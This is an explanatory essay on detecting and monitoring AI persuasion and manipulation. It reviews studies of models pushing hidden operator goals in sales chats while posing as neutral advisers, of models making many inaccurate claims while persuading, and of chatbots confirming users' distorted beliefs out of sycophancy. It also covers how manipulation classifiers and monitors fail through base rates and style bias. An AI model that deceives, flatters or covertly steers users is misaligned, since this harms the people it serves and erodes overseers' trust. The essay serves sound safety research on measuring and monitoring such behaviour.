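A high score seems a fair reason for a person to review a chat, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone of manipulation. A low score is even less informative, because the deceptions that matter most may be written in a neutral tone. The four strategies are also a worse guide than the eight DeepMind cues, which experts at least chose with manipulation in mind.

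Researchers could use a fairly simple test to measure how much of a detector's score depends on style. They would write four kinds of messages on the same topics, with the facts checked: honest and passionate, honest and calm, deceptive and passionate, and deceptive and calm. If a detector's scores differed between the passionate and calm messages but not between the honest and deceptive ones, it would be measuring tone. Ji and colleagues' detector would almost certainly give that result, so it would be more useful to test whether a detector trained on labels for manipulation, such as the one from *ChatbotManip*, does any better.

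## Would such a detector catch a stronger model?

Detectors trained on simulated debates learn from models that are already old, such as GPT-4o, which labelled Ji and colleagues' debates. The chatbots people would want to monitor in late 2026 are far more capable.

A simple, direct test would be to train a detector on debates written by an older model, collect persuasive messages from a 2026 frontier model, and ask people who haven't seen the detector's scores to rate those messages. The detector would pass if it matched the new ratings about as well as it matches ratings of the old debates. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

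### The closest existing experiment

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, trained detectors on text from one group of models and tested them on text from another. They study sales chats in which a company gives its assistant a goal the customer can't see. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

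The team studied 540 everyday decisions and 15 models. They first identified which option each model preferred and then made the other option the goal, so any rise in recommendations for it had to come from the instruction. Two open models from 2024 labelled all 619,600 replies. The hardest task for the detectors was deciding whether a reply that pushes the goal exploits the customer's difficulty or argues from the merits of the product.

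The training replies came from nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The best detector, a fine-tuned version of the small model DeBERTa, correctly classified 79% to 83% of new replies from those model families, compared with 50% for guessing. It correctly classified 85% of replies from GPT and Gemini models, which were not in its training data. Accuracy clearly did not drop on these models. The slight rise probably reflects the choice of models, because replies from the Mistral family were unusually hard to classify.

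This is the best available evidence that a detector can carry over to newer generators, though the same two models labelled both the training and test replies. Two people checked 300 of the replies, and the models' labels for exploitation agreed with theirs at κ = 0.89. That figure excludes 48 replies on which the two people disagreed, so it is weak evidence about borderline cases.

The experiment also couldn't test GPT-6.1-sol, the model that matters most here, because it pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. That left only 20 replies to classify, too few for a result. The other GPT and Gemini models have names like "mini" and "Flash", which companies give to their smaller, cheaper versions.

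Jiang and colleagues also measured how well the detector performs when something other than the model is new. AUROC is the percentage of pairs of exploitative and non-exploitative replies in which the detector scores the exploitative reply higher. Chance is 50%. The baselines differ because some comparisons had fewer training examples, so only the drop within each row is meaningful.

| What was new in the test | AUROC when training included it | AUROC when it didn't |
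|---|---|---|
| Subject area, such as travel or health | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Model family | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Wording of the customer's difficulty | 88.4% | 82.2% |
| Type of difficulty | 84.0% | 73.0% |

Detection suffered far more from a new type of customer difficulty than from a new model family, probably because the models used different tactics for each type. With customers short of money, they mostly presented the cost as a saving or an investment. With customers who had nobody to ask, they often offered to be the one the customer could rely on. A stronger model may therefore be hard to detect because it persuades in new ways, even if its prose style doesn't make detection harder.

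A second task was to tell whether a push came from a hidden goal or from the model's own preference. On the unseen GPT and Gemini models, AUROC was about 94% when the company had only stated its goal. When the company also told the assistant to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, AUROC fell to 53%. The two annotators also struggled with 50 such replies, judging 56% and 66% of them correctly, while the detector judged 58% correctly.

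### Evidence from neighbouring tasks

Research on detecting machine-written text also suggests that a new generator can be a fairly small problem. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), neural detectors lost 0.78% of their F1 score on text from a new generator and 2.95% on text from a new domain. When one strong detector sorted text into three categories instead of two, it lost 4.9% and 18.2% respectively. Jiang and colleagues found almost no loss from a new subject area, but all their subject areas shared the same short chat format.

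*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* found that misses varied greatly between new models, but it tested older kinds of classifier that work on a list of measured text features. Fine-tuned language models may be more robust. Neither study is about persuasion, however, and an authorship detector looks for the style that a rhetoric detector should ignore.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, warnings greatly reduced a manipulative agent's influence, but they relied on access to the agent's own plan of which tactics to use. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics with an independent classifier, agreement was close to chance (κ below 0.11).

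### How the strongest models persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

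The human persuaders ranged from crowd workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Compared with a non-political chat, crowd workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, the debaters by 8.3 and the models by about 13.

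Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose by one point, which could be chance. In the same experiment, some of the AI persuaders had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. These limits removed the AI's advantage:

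| Persuader | Shift in opinion | Words per message | Claims per conversation | Words per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 9.7 points | 59 | about 5 | about 60 |
| AI with human speed and length | about 9.7 | 55 | about 12 | about 29 |
| AI without limits | about 14 | 294 | about 37 | about 52 |

A claim here is any statement that someone could fact-check. The debaters' claim count and the last column are rough estimates from the study's published averages.

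Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from delivering more information. That is plausible, but the number of claims can't explain everything, because the limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. The limits also changed speed and length together, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

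The last column is a problem for a rhetoric detector. Per word, the unlimited AI made claims only slightly more often than the coached debaters. Most of its extra claims came from writing about seven times as much text. A detector that scores one passage at a time doesn't measure the total, so it would detect little difference between the two. The AI's messages are also more than four times as long as the 63-word arguments that Ji and colleagues used for training. The human debaters' messages, which were less persuasive, are much closer to that length.

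The AI didn't sound more heated, either. It used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, although it also hedged less.

The fourth experiment measured how much people donated to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, raised the average gift by 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 7 pence. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effects of the policy chats also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

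### More claims, and more false ones

In the first three experiments, every AI persuader had instructions to rely on information, so the results don't show which approach these models would choose on their own. The instructions came from an earlier project that compared different approaches. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK and 707 political issues. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the study as its own and says *Science* published it on 4 December 2025.

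Each conversation used one of eight prompts. Conversations with the prompt to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. Deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views, also did worse. An operator who wanted the most influence would therefore have little reason to use the moral appeals that a rhetoric detector is good at finding.

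A persuasive model needn't be large or new. The 2025 team trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, then sent only that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone could run such a system without a frontier company's safeguards.

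The information prompt also made some models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate with that prompt, compared with 78% with the others. In the most persuasive conditions overall, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

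The falsehoods don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Participants are poor at noticing falsehoods, though. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

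### One true statistic and one false one

Consider this sentence: "Canvassing works: from 2016 to 2023 one British firm raised £824,297 for Save the Children, and 91% of its donors were still giving five years later." The first figure is real and comes from the 2026 study. The second is an invention for this example. A detector for empirical arguments might give these illustrative scores:

| Version of the sentence | Empirical score | True statistics |
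|---|---|---|
| Both statistics | 0.95 | 1 of 2 |
| Only the £824,297 | 0.90 | 1 of 1 |
| Only the 91% | 0.90 | 0 of 1 |

As with the made-up supplement trial, the false version scores as high as the true one, and adding the false statistic to the true version raises its score. A stronger model that wins arguments with dozens of such false claims would have a high empirical score and low emotional and moral scores, much like an honest expert.

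Jiang and colleagues' sales chats show that more training on the same kind of text wouldn't solve this. They kept a reply fixed and changed one sentence in the customer's message to its opposite, for example from "money is extremely tight" to "money is not an issue". In 4,226 cases, this changed whether the reply counted as exploitative. On these cases, a detector that read only the reply scored exactly 50%, while one that also read the customer's message scored 96%.

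To check a statistic, a detector needs a source. The 2025 study used web search to provide one. GPT-4o picked out each claim, and a version of GPT-4o with search access rated its accuracy from 0 to 100. On 198 messages, these ratings had a 0.84 correlation with those of professional fact-checkers. Such a system would probably separate the two halves of the example sentence. However, GPT-4o had also written all 198 messages, so the check doesn't show how well the method handles a newer model's errors.

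### Could debates by GPT-6 Luna serve as a test?

*To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) provides a newer set of 480 simulated debates, each lasting 20 rounds. It paired OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in every combination, including each model with itself. One model argued that climate change has mainly human causes, argued that it has mainly natural causes, or took a neutral position. Its partner had no assigned position. In half of the debates, the first model was also told to manipulate and persuade its partner.

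The researchers measured the models' opinions, not their tactics. Both models rated the statement under debate from 0 to 6 before, during and after the conversation, and a separate tally recorded whether each accepted or rejected the other's arguments. The gap between the two models' ratings grew by 0.23 points on average without the instruction and shrank by 0.21 with it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.063). Even a real narrowing wouldn't prove persuasion, because the model trying to persuade could be the one that changed its rating. The choice of models mattered more, with two copies of Luna ending 1.26 points closer together and mixed pairs ending 0.70 to 0.83 points further apart.

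The transcripts could be useful raw material. Luna wrote about 9,600 of the 19,200 messages, including 2,400 under the instruction to manipulate, and there are matching debates without that instruction. But the instruction can't serve as the label, because it gave the model a goal and no particular tactic, and nobody has checked whether it made the messages more manipulative. People would have to rate them first. All the debates are also about one question, so even a good result might not hold for other topics.

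The assigned positions may be more useful for testing a detector than the instruction to manipulate. For example, one model argues that climate change is mainly natural, which the scientific evidence contradicts, while its counterpart defends the mainstream view. If a detector gave both sides similar empirical scores, that would confirm, for a GPT-6 model, that the score doesn't track truth. The early rounds would be best for this test, because Luna tended to drift towards the mainstream view when it had to argue against it.

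### Why an old detector might still work

The best reason for optimism is that a newer model still has to use appeals that are as old as Aristotle, in words that people recognise as frightening, moral or factual. The sales-chat results support this, since detectors trained on small open models also worked on GPT and Gemini. Those detectors didn't depend much on stock phrases. AUROC fell by only 3.2 points when another model paraphrased the replies and avoided telltale wording such as "given your".

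That argument is weaker when someone has tried to hide the persuasion, because Modzelewski and colleagues found that subtle rewrites made persuasion much harder to detect.

Retraining also takes little compute. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on one type of data-centre chip, the A100, and their pipeline could produce new debates with a newer generator. In the sales chats, replacing part of the training data with examples of hidden goals raised the detector's AUROC on such goals from 53% to 84% for the unseen GPT and Gemini models, without adding data. Training on the task seems to matter more than model size. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which judged replies without such training, were right only about 62% of the time.

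Retraining needs examples of manipulation, and the best-behaved models may refuse to write them. GPT-6.1-sol would have been a poor source of manipulative sales talk because it almost never followed the hidden goal. Refusing also makes such a model less of a threat, but if an attacker finds a way around the refusal, the detector would have to classify text in a style it had never been trained on.

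A new model may need a new alarm threshold even if the detector ranks its manipulative messages above its ordinary ones. In the propaganda experiments by Jose and colleagues, GPT-4o's neutral articles averaged 1.2 rhetorical techniques, while those by Llama 3.1 and Mistral averaged 2.6. A threshold that suits one model's ordinary writing could cause many false alarms with another's.

### What would settle the question

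The missing test, of whether the detector does worse on a newer model, would be practical to run. Suppose the detector's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.65 on old debates, and researchers want an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 0.55 on the newer model's arguments. Under the standard formula for comparing two correlations, they would need about 640 arguments in each group. Ji and colleagues' volunteers have already rated 587, nearly enough for the old group. Rating 640 new arguments four times each would take 256 people doing ten ratings each, fewer than the 355 in the original study.

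The new arguments should cover the same topics and come in two lengths, around 60 words and around 300. If the correlation fell only for the long arguments, users could try splitting them before scoring. If it fell for both lengths, the detector would probably need newer training data. The researchers would also have to re-estimate the noise ceiling for the new ratings.

The most realistic test material would be the conversations from the 2026 experiments, where strong models changed real people's minds. The team has published only 24 example transcripts because AISI policy prevents them from sharing the rest, partly because they often contain personal data and partly because transcripts labeled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a more persuasive model. But the team does publish measures computed from the transcripts, so they could run Ji and colleagues' detector themselves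 and release the scores beside the existing counts of accurate and inaccurate claims. That would show whether the empirical score is lower in conversations with many inaccurate claims.

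## Can these detectors monitor AI persuasion at scale?

A company or regulator might run a detector over millions of messages to flag individual ones for someone to act on, to estimate how common manipulation is, or to track whether it is rising. A detector can be good enough for one of these jobs and useless for another. Flagging individual messages requires very few false alarms. Estimating how common manipulation is can work even with many false alarms, as long as the company or regulator knows how many there are. Tracking a trend can work even when the error rate is unknown, as long as that rate stays the same over time.

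### Flagging single messages

Suppose a service carries a million messages and 0.1% of them are manipulative. The detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Manipulative | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 49,950 | 50,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 949,050 | 949,250 |

Only 1.6% of the alarms are correct. A reviewer who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 21 working weeks to find the 800 manipulative messages.

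On a test set that was half manipulative, the same detector would have a precision of 94% and an F1 score of 0.86. The only difference is the base rate, the share of all messages that are manipulative. Researchers often test on balanced data, so you can't tell from a high published F1 how many alarms will be right in use. A false positive rate of 5% is also optimistic. In tests by Modzelewski and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Mini wrongly flagged roughly 23% of the non-persuasive news passages.

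A stricter threshold helps a little. If the detector caught 40% of the manipulative messages and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the honest ones, 7% of the alarms would be right. Passing every alarm to a second detector with the original error rates would raise the figure to 20%, but only if the two made independent mistakes, which they probably wouldn't if both were trained on GPT-4o's labels.

Flagging accounts works better than flagging individual messages. An honest account that sends 200 messages would get about 10 false alarms. If 30% of another account's 200 messages were manipulative, it would get about 55 alarms, which is easy to tell from 10 even though no single alarm is reliable. But false alarms cluster in certain honest accounts. A famine charity, for example, sends many emotional messages, and a rhetoric detector might flag half of them.

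### Estimating how common manipulation is

In the example, the detector flags 5.075% of all messages, about fifty times the true share of manipulative ones. Known error rates make it possible to correct this. Let p be the true share, s the share of manipulative messages the detector catches and f the share of honest messages it wrongly flags. The share it flags altogether is

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f,

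and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

With the numbers above, p = (0.05075 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.001, which is exactly right.

If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest messages in testing but flags 6% of them on the service, perhaps because people there write more emotionally, it will flag 6.074% of all messages. The corrected estimate is then (0.06074 − 0.05) / 0.75 ≈ 1.4%, about fourteen times the true rate of 0.1%. If the detector instead flagged 4% of honest messages on the service, the estimate would be −1.2%, which is obviously wrong because a rate can't be negative.

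The same mistake would hardly matter if manipulation were common. If the true share were 20%, the estimate would be 21%. When manipulation is rare, nearly everything the detector flags is an error, and the estimate is a small difference between two much larger numbers.

Error rates therefore have to be measured on the text being monitored, which takes a lot of labelling. Someone would have to label about 84,000 honest messages from the service to bring the estimate's standard error down to 0.1%, the true share of manipulative messages. Labelling 84,000 random messages and counting the manipulative ones would be about nine times as precise if the labellers never made a mistake. But if they wrongly called 1% of honest messages manipulative, their count would come to 1.1%, eleven times the true share. Given how often people disagree about these labels, nobody can currently measure a share as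 small as 0.1% with much confidence.

### Sixty years of presidential debates

A constant error rate distorts a trend less. If the share of manipulative messages doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the share flagged by the detector would correctly rise, from 5.075% to 5.15%. But if the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 5.1%, the flagged share would increase by more than that, even if the amount of manipulation stayed the same.

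Ji and colleagues used their detector to study a trend in rhetoric, not manipulation. They scored 3,307 arguments by the major-party candidates in US presidential debates from 1960 to 2020, covering 13 elections. For each argument, they compared the average of the cognitive scores (causal and empirical) with the average of the affective scores (emotional and moral). Affective appeals rose relative to cognitive ones by 0.0025 a year (p < 0.001), or 0.15 over sixty years.

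They also found small differences between the parties:

| Strategy | Republicans compared with Democrats |
|---|---|
| Emotional | 0.021 higher |
| Causal | 0.029 lower |
| Empirical | 0.036 lower |
| Moral | 0.027 lower |

Errors that vary by party could easily produce the party gaps. On simulated debates, the detector's scores typically differed from GPT-4o's by between 0.07 and 0.13. Random errors of that size mostly cancel out over thousands of arguments, but a consistent error of 0.03 against one party would be enough to create the gaps. The generator's political lean could cause such an error if it led the detector to underrate conservative moral appeals.

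The sixty-year trend is larger and harder to dismiss, but the length of the arguments is a serious problem. Ji and colleagues count any uninterrupted speech of at least five words as one argument. The first debate of 1960 opened with eight-minute statements, while in the first debate of 2020 candidates interrupted each other constantly. Suppose that full answers have an empirical score of 0.4 in every year and interjections have a score of 0.1. If interjections grow from 10% to 60% of all arguments, the average falls from 0.37 to 0.22, even though candidates answer questions the same way. This would lower the cognitive average by 0.075, half of the trend, unless the affective scores fell too. Repeating the analysis on arguments of similar length would be an easy check.

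The human ratings aren't enough to confirm the trend, because they cover only debates from 2000 to 2012. The trend depends most on the earliest and latest debates, where nobody has compared the detector's ratings with people's. The p-value also overstates the evidence. Arguments by the same candidate resemble each other, so the data are closer to 13 independent observations, one per election, than to 3,307.

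Ji and colleagues also report that both parties relied far more on emotional than on empirical arguments, by 0.277 on average. This comparison further assumes that a score of 0.5 from the emotional model means as much as a 0.5 from the separately trained empirical model. The rise in emotional rhetoric is probably at least partly real, but the party gaps are too small to believe without a check against human labels from each party.

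### Correcting an estimate with a few human labels

A small human-labelled sample can correct this kind of error. The researcher runs the detector on everything, has people label a random sample, and measures the average difference between people and the detector on that sample. The corrected average is

detector's average on all texts + average of (human score − detector score) on the sample.

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Here is an invented example for emotional appeals:

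| Period | Detector, all texts | Detector, sample | People, sample | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early debates | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Late debates | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The detector scored early speeches too low and late ones too high, so the apparent rise of 0.10 disappears.

If the differences between human ratings and the detector's scores on the real debates have a standard deviation of 0.2, then labeling 100 arguments from each end of the period would give the corrected change a standard error of about 0.03. That is precise enough to confirm or reject a rise of 0.15. Estimating the party gaps with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 800 labeled arguments per party. Ji and colleagues have ratings for 147 debate arguments, or roughly 73 per party, which gives a standard error of 0.033, about as large as the gaps.

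The same idea gives a more precise estimate of how common manipulation is from the same number of labels. In the million-message example, suppose people can label 10,000 messages perfectly. A random sample would contain about 10 manipulative messages, giving an estimate of 1,000 in total with a standard error of about 320. If people instead labelled 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged messages, the standard error would fall to about 210. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 manipulative messages that the detector missed, because a sample of 5,000 unflagged messages would contain only about one of them.

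In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often automatic labels lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 language models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Most tests compared two groups of texts, for example to see whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if human labels led to a different one.

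Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models about 50%. Even GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and missed the difference in 32% of the cases where they showed one. High accuracy didn't reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to them half the time, because the result depends on whether the labeling errors differ between the groups. Passing Calderon and colleagues' test for replacing annotators didn't guarantee sound conclusions either.

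These figures may not apply directly to a trained detector. Much of the danger Baumann and colleagues describe comes from researchers being free to try different models and prompts until one gives the result they want. This way, a researcher could produce a false significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses that had no real one. Users of Ji and colleagues' detector have fewer such choices once it is trained. Results near the usual significance threshold of 0.05 were also the least reliable, and the p-value for the debate trend is far below that threshold.

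One correction method reduced false positives to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, corrected methods missed many more real differences, up to 60 percentage points more than simply mixing human and machine labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any method that included a language model. Anyone who can get 1,000 good labels for a simple comparison may therefore not need the detector.

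Correcting the detector also relies on accurate human labels. Raters who recognise a candidate may judge the same sentence differently depending on the candidate's party, and correcting the detector to match their labels would build that bias into the result.

### Classifiers on real chatbot conversations

Anthropic has already run classifiers on 1.5 million real conversations with its chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. This overlaps with manipulation, but it can occur without the AI trying to influence anyone.

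A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe risk, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

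The 0.076% figure is subject to the base-rate problem. If Opus wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 1,300 as severe, false alarms would account for the whole figure. In the human check, more than 95% of the ratings were within one severity level of a person's, but that counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match, so it doesn't show how accurate the severe ratings are. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. With 1.5 million conversations, the confidence intervals are very narrow, but they cover only sampling error, not classifier mistakes. Sharma and colleagues rightly warn against treating their figures as precise. The difference between conversations about relationships and those about software is more trustworthy because it is so large.

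The kind of influence they found poses a more basic problem for a detector trained on debates. Beliefs were most often at risk because Claude agreed with people too readily, and outright fabrication was rare. In one group of conversations, Claude responded to fears of surveillance with words like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". Ji and colleagues' debates contain very little agreement, so their training data has almost no examples of this behaviour. User complaints wouldn't reveal it reliably either, since people gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average.

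Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common and rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of this, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. People may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Classifier errors could also have contributed, because even though the same classifier was used for every month, it may misjudge the style of a new Claude model more often than that of an old one.

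### A campaign that published its own instructions

Conversations with Claude rarely show what an outside manipulator wants. Researchers got unusually direct evidence of such aims from a real influence campaign, whose operators forgot to delete it. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles for *Propaganda Forensics* from 84 websites posing as news outlets. The French government agency VIGINUM and the security researchers of Insikt Group had linked the sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation.

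The researchers used a language model to search the articles for leftover traces of the instructions used to write them. It found traces in 238 articles, such as comments on the task, stray English, or a claim to be an expert with 30 years of experience. One article still contained a ten-point checklist of how the model that wrote it had followed its instructions. That model had rewritten a source article in French, removed references to other media, condemned Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky, and praised Vladimir Putin. According to the checklist, it had also "subtly" added some economic criticism, although the source hadn't mentioned the French economy.

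The instructions in this checklist show what a real operator wanted, whereas researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated debate. Philosophers who define manipulation by hidden intent would ask for this evidence of what the operator wanted.

The traces are also useful for flagging, because real newspapers don't publish instructions to praise Putin. Suppose such a trace appeared in only 9% of manipulative articles and in one honest article in 100,000. In a million articles, 1,000 of them manipulative, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10. Combining articles by website helps here too, because traces of some kind appeared in only 9% of the articles but on 50 of the 84 websites. Many of the traces show only that a machine wrote the text, though, and a more careful operator would delete them all.

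Icard and colleagues also compared the campaign's articles with 2,385 articles from a French newspaper group. Quotations appeared in 11% of the campaign's sentences and 32% of the newspapers', which fits the instruction to remove other media. The campaign's articles were also more negative and slightly more subjective (0.54 compared with 0.48). But people wrote the newspaper articles, so some of the differences may be typical of machine-written news in general. Honest news written by the same models would be a better comparison. The full checklist also comes from a single article, so it is weaker evidence about the instructions behind the other 2,645.

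### What laws and company policies require

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. This ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in harmful ways.

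The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept this ban. Legislators adopted the changes on 8 July, with effect from 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The amendment also added two bans that start on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

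The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce systemic risks from their most capable models, and harmful manipulation is one of the four risks it names. Two companies approach this risk differently in their policies.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on testing before release. Version 3.1, from April, sets a warning level, which the company calls exploratory, for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so add to severe, large-scale harm. If a model reaches that level, the company has to assess the model's safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing it to the public.

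OpenAI relies more on monitoring after release. In April 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of OpenAI's main policy on severe risks. The company would instead handle it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the company's public summary under the EU code, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. However, it has no graded risk levels for manipulation like those for cyberattacks, and it recommends monitoring over pre-release tests.

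That is a reasonable choice for influence campaigns, since testing a model can't show who will misuse it. But it relies heavily on monitoring, and the framework lists classifiers and human review as safeguards without setting a maximum error rate for them. It would be useful to require the company to publish false-alarm and miss rates measured on a random sample of its own traffic.

### Large effects in the laboratory, little evidence outside it

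None of these monitoring methods measures how many people changed their minds. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders moved political opinions by 12.9 points out of 100, and 1.9 points remained months later. Participants had agreed to discuss a political issue with a stranger, and no opposing persuader competed for their attention. Outside the laboratory, people can leave such a conversation, and most never start one.

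There is little field evidence. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. That is probably an underestimate, because few people return to a chatbot to report what they did next. These signs also aren't evidence of deliberate persuasion. Icard and colleagues studied what a campaign published, but not whether it changed readers' beliefs.

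Even a real effect would be very hard to detect in the field, so weak field evidence doesn't mean that the effects are small. If 1% of voters had a conversation as persuasive as those in the laboratory, the average opinion would move by about 0.13 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment comparing two random groups of voters would need about 835,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

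A chatbot company could run a much smaller study. Whenever a consenting user raised a political question, the company could randomly choose between the chatbot's usual behaviour and a version with strict instructions to stay neutral, then ask for the user's opinion a few weeks later. Under the same assumptions, the study would need about 85 people per group to detect an effect as large as the one in the laboratory, and about 8,500 to detect one a tenth as large.
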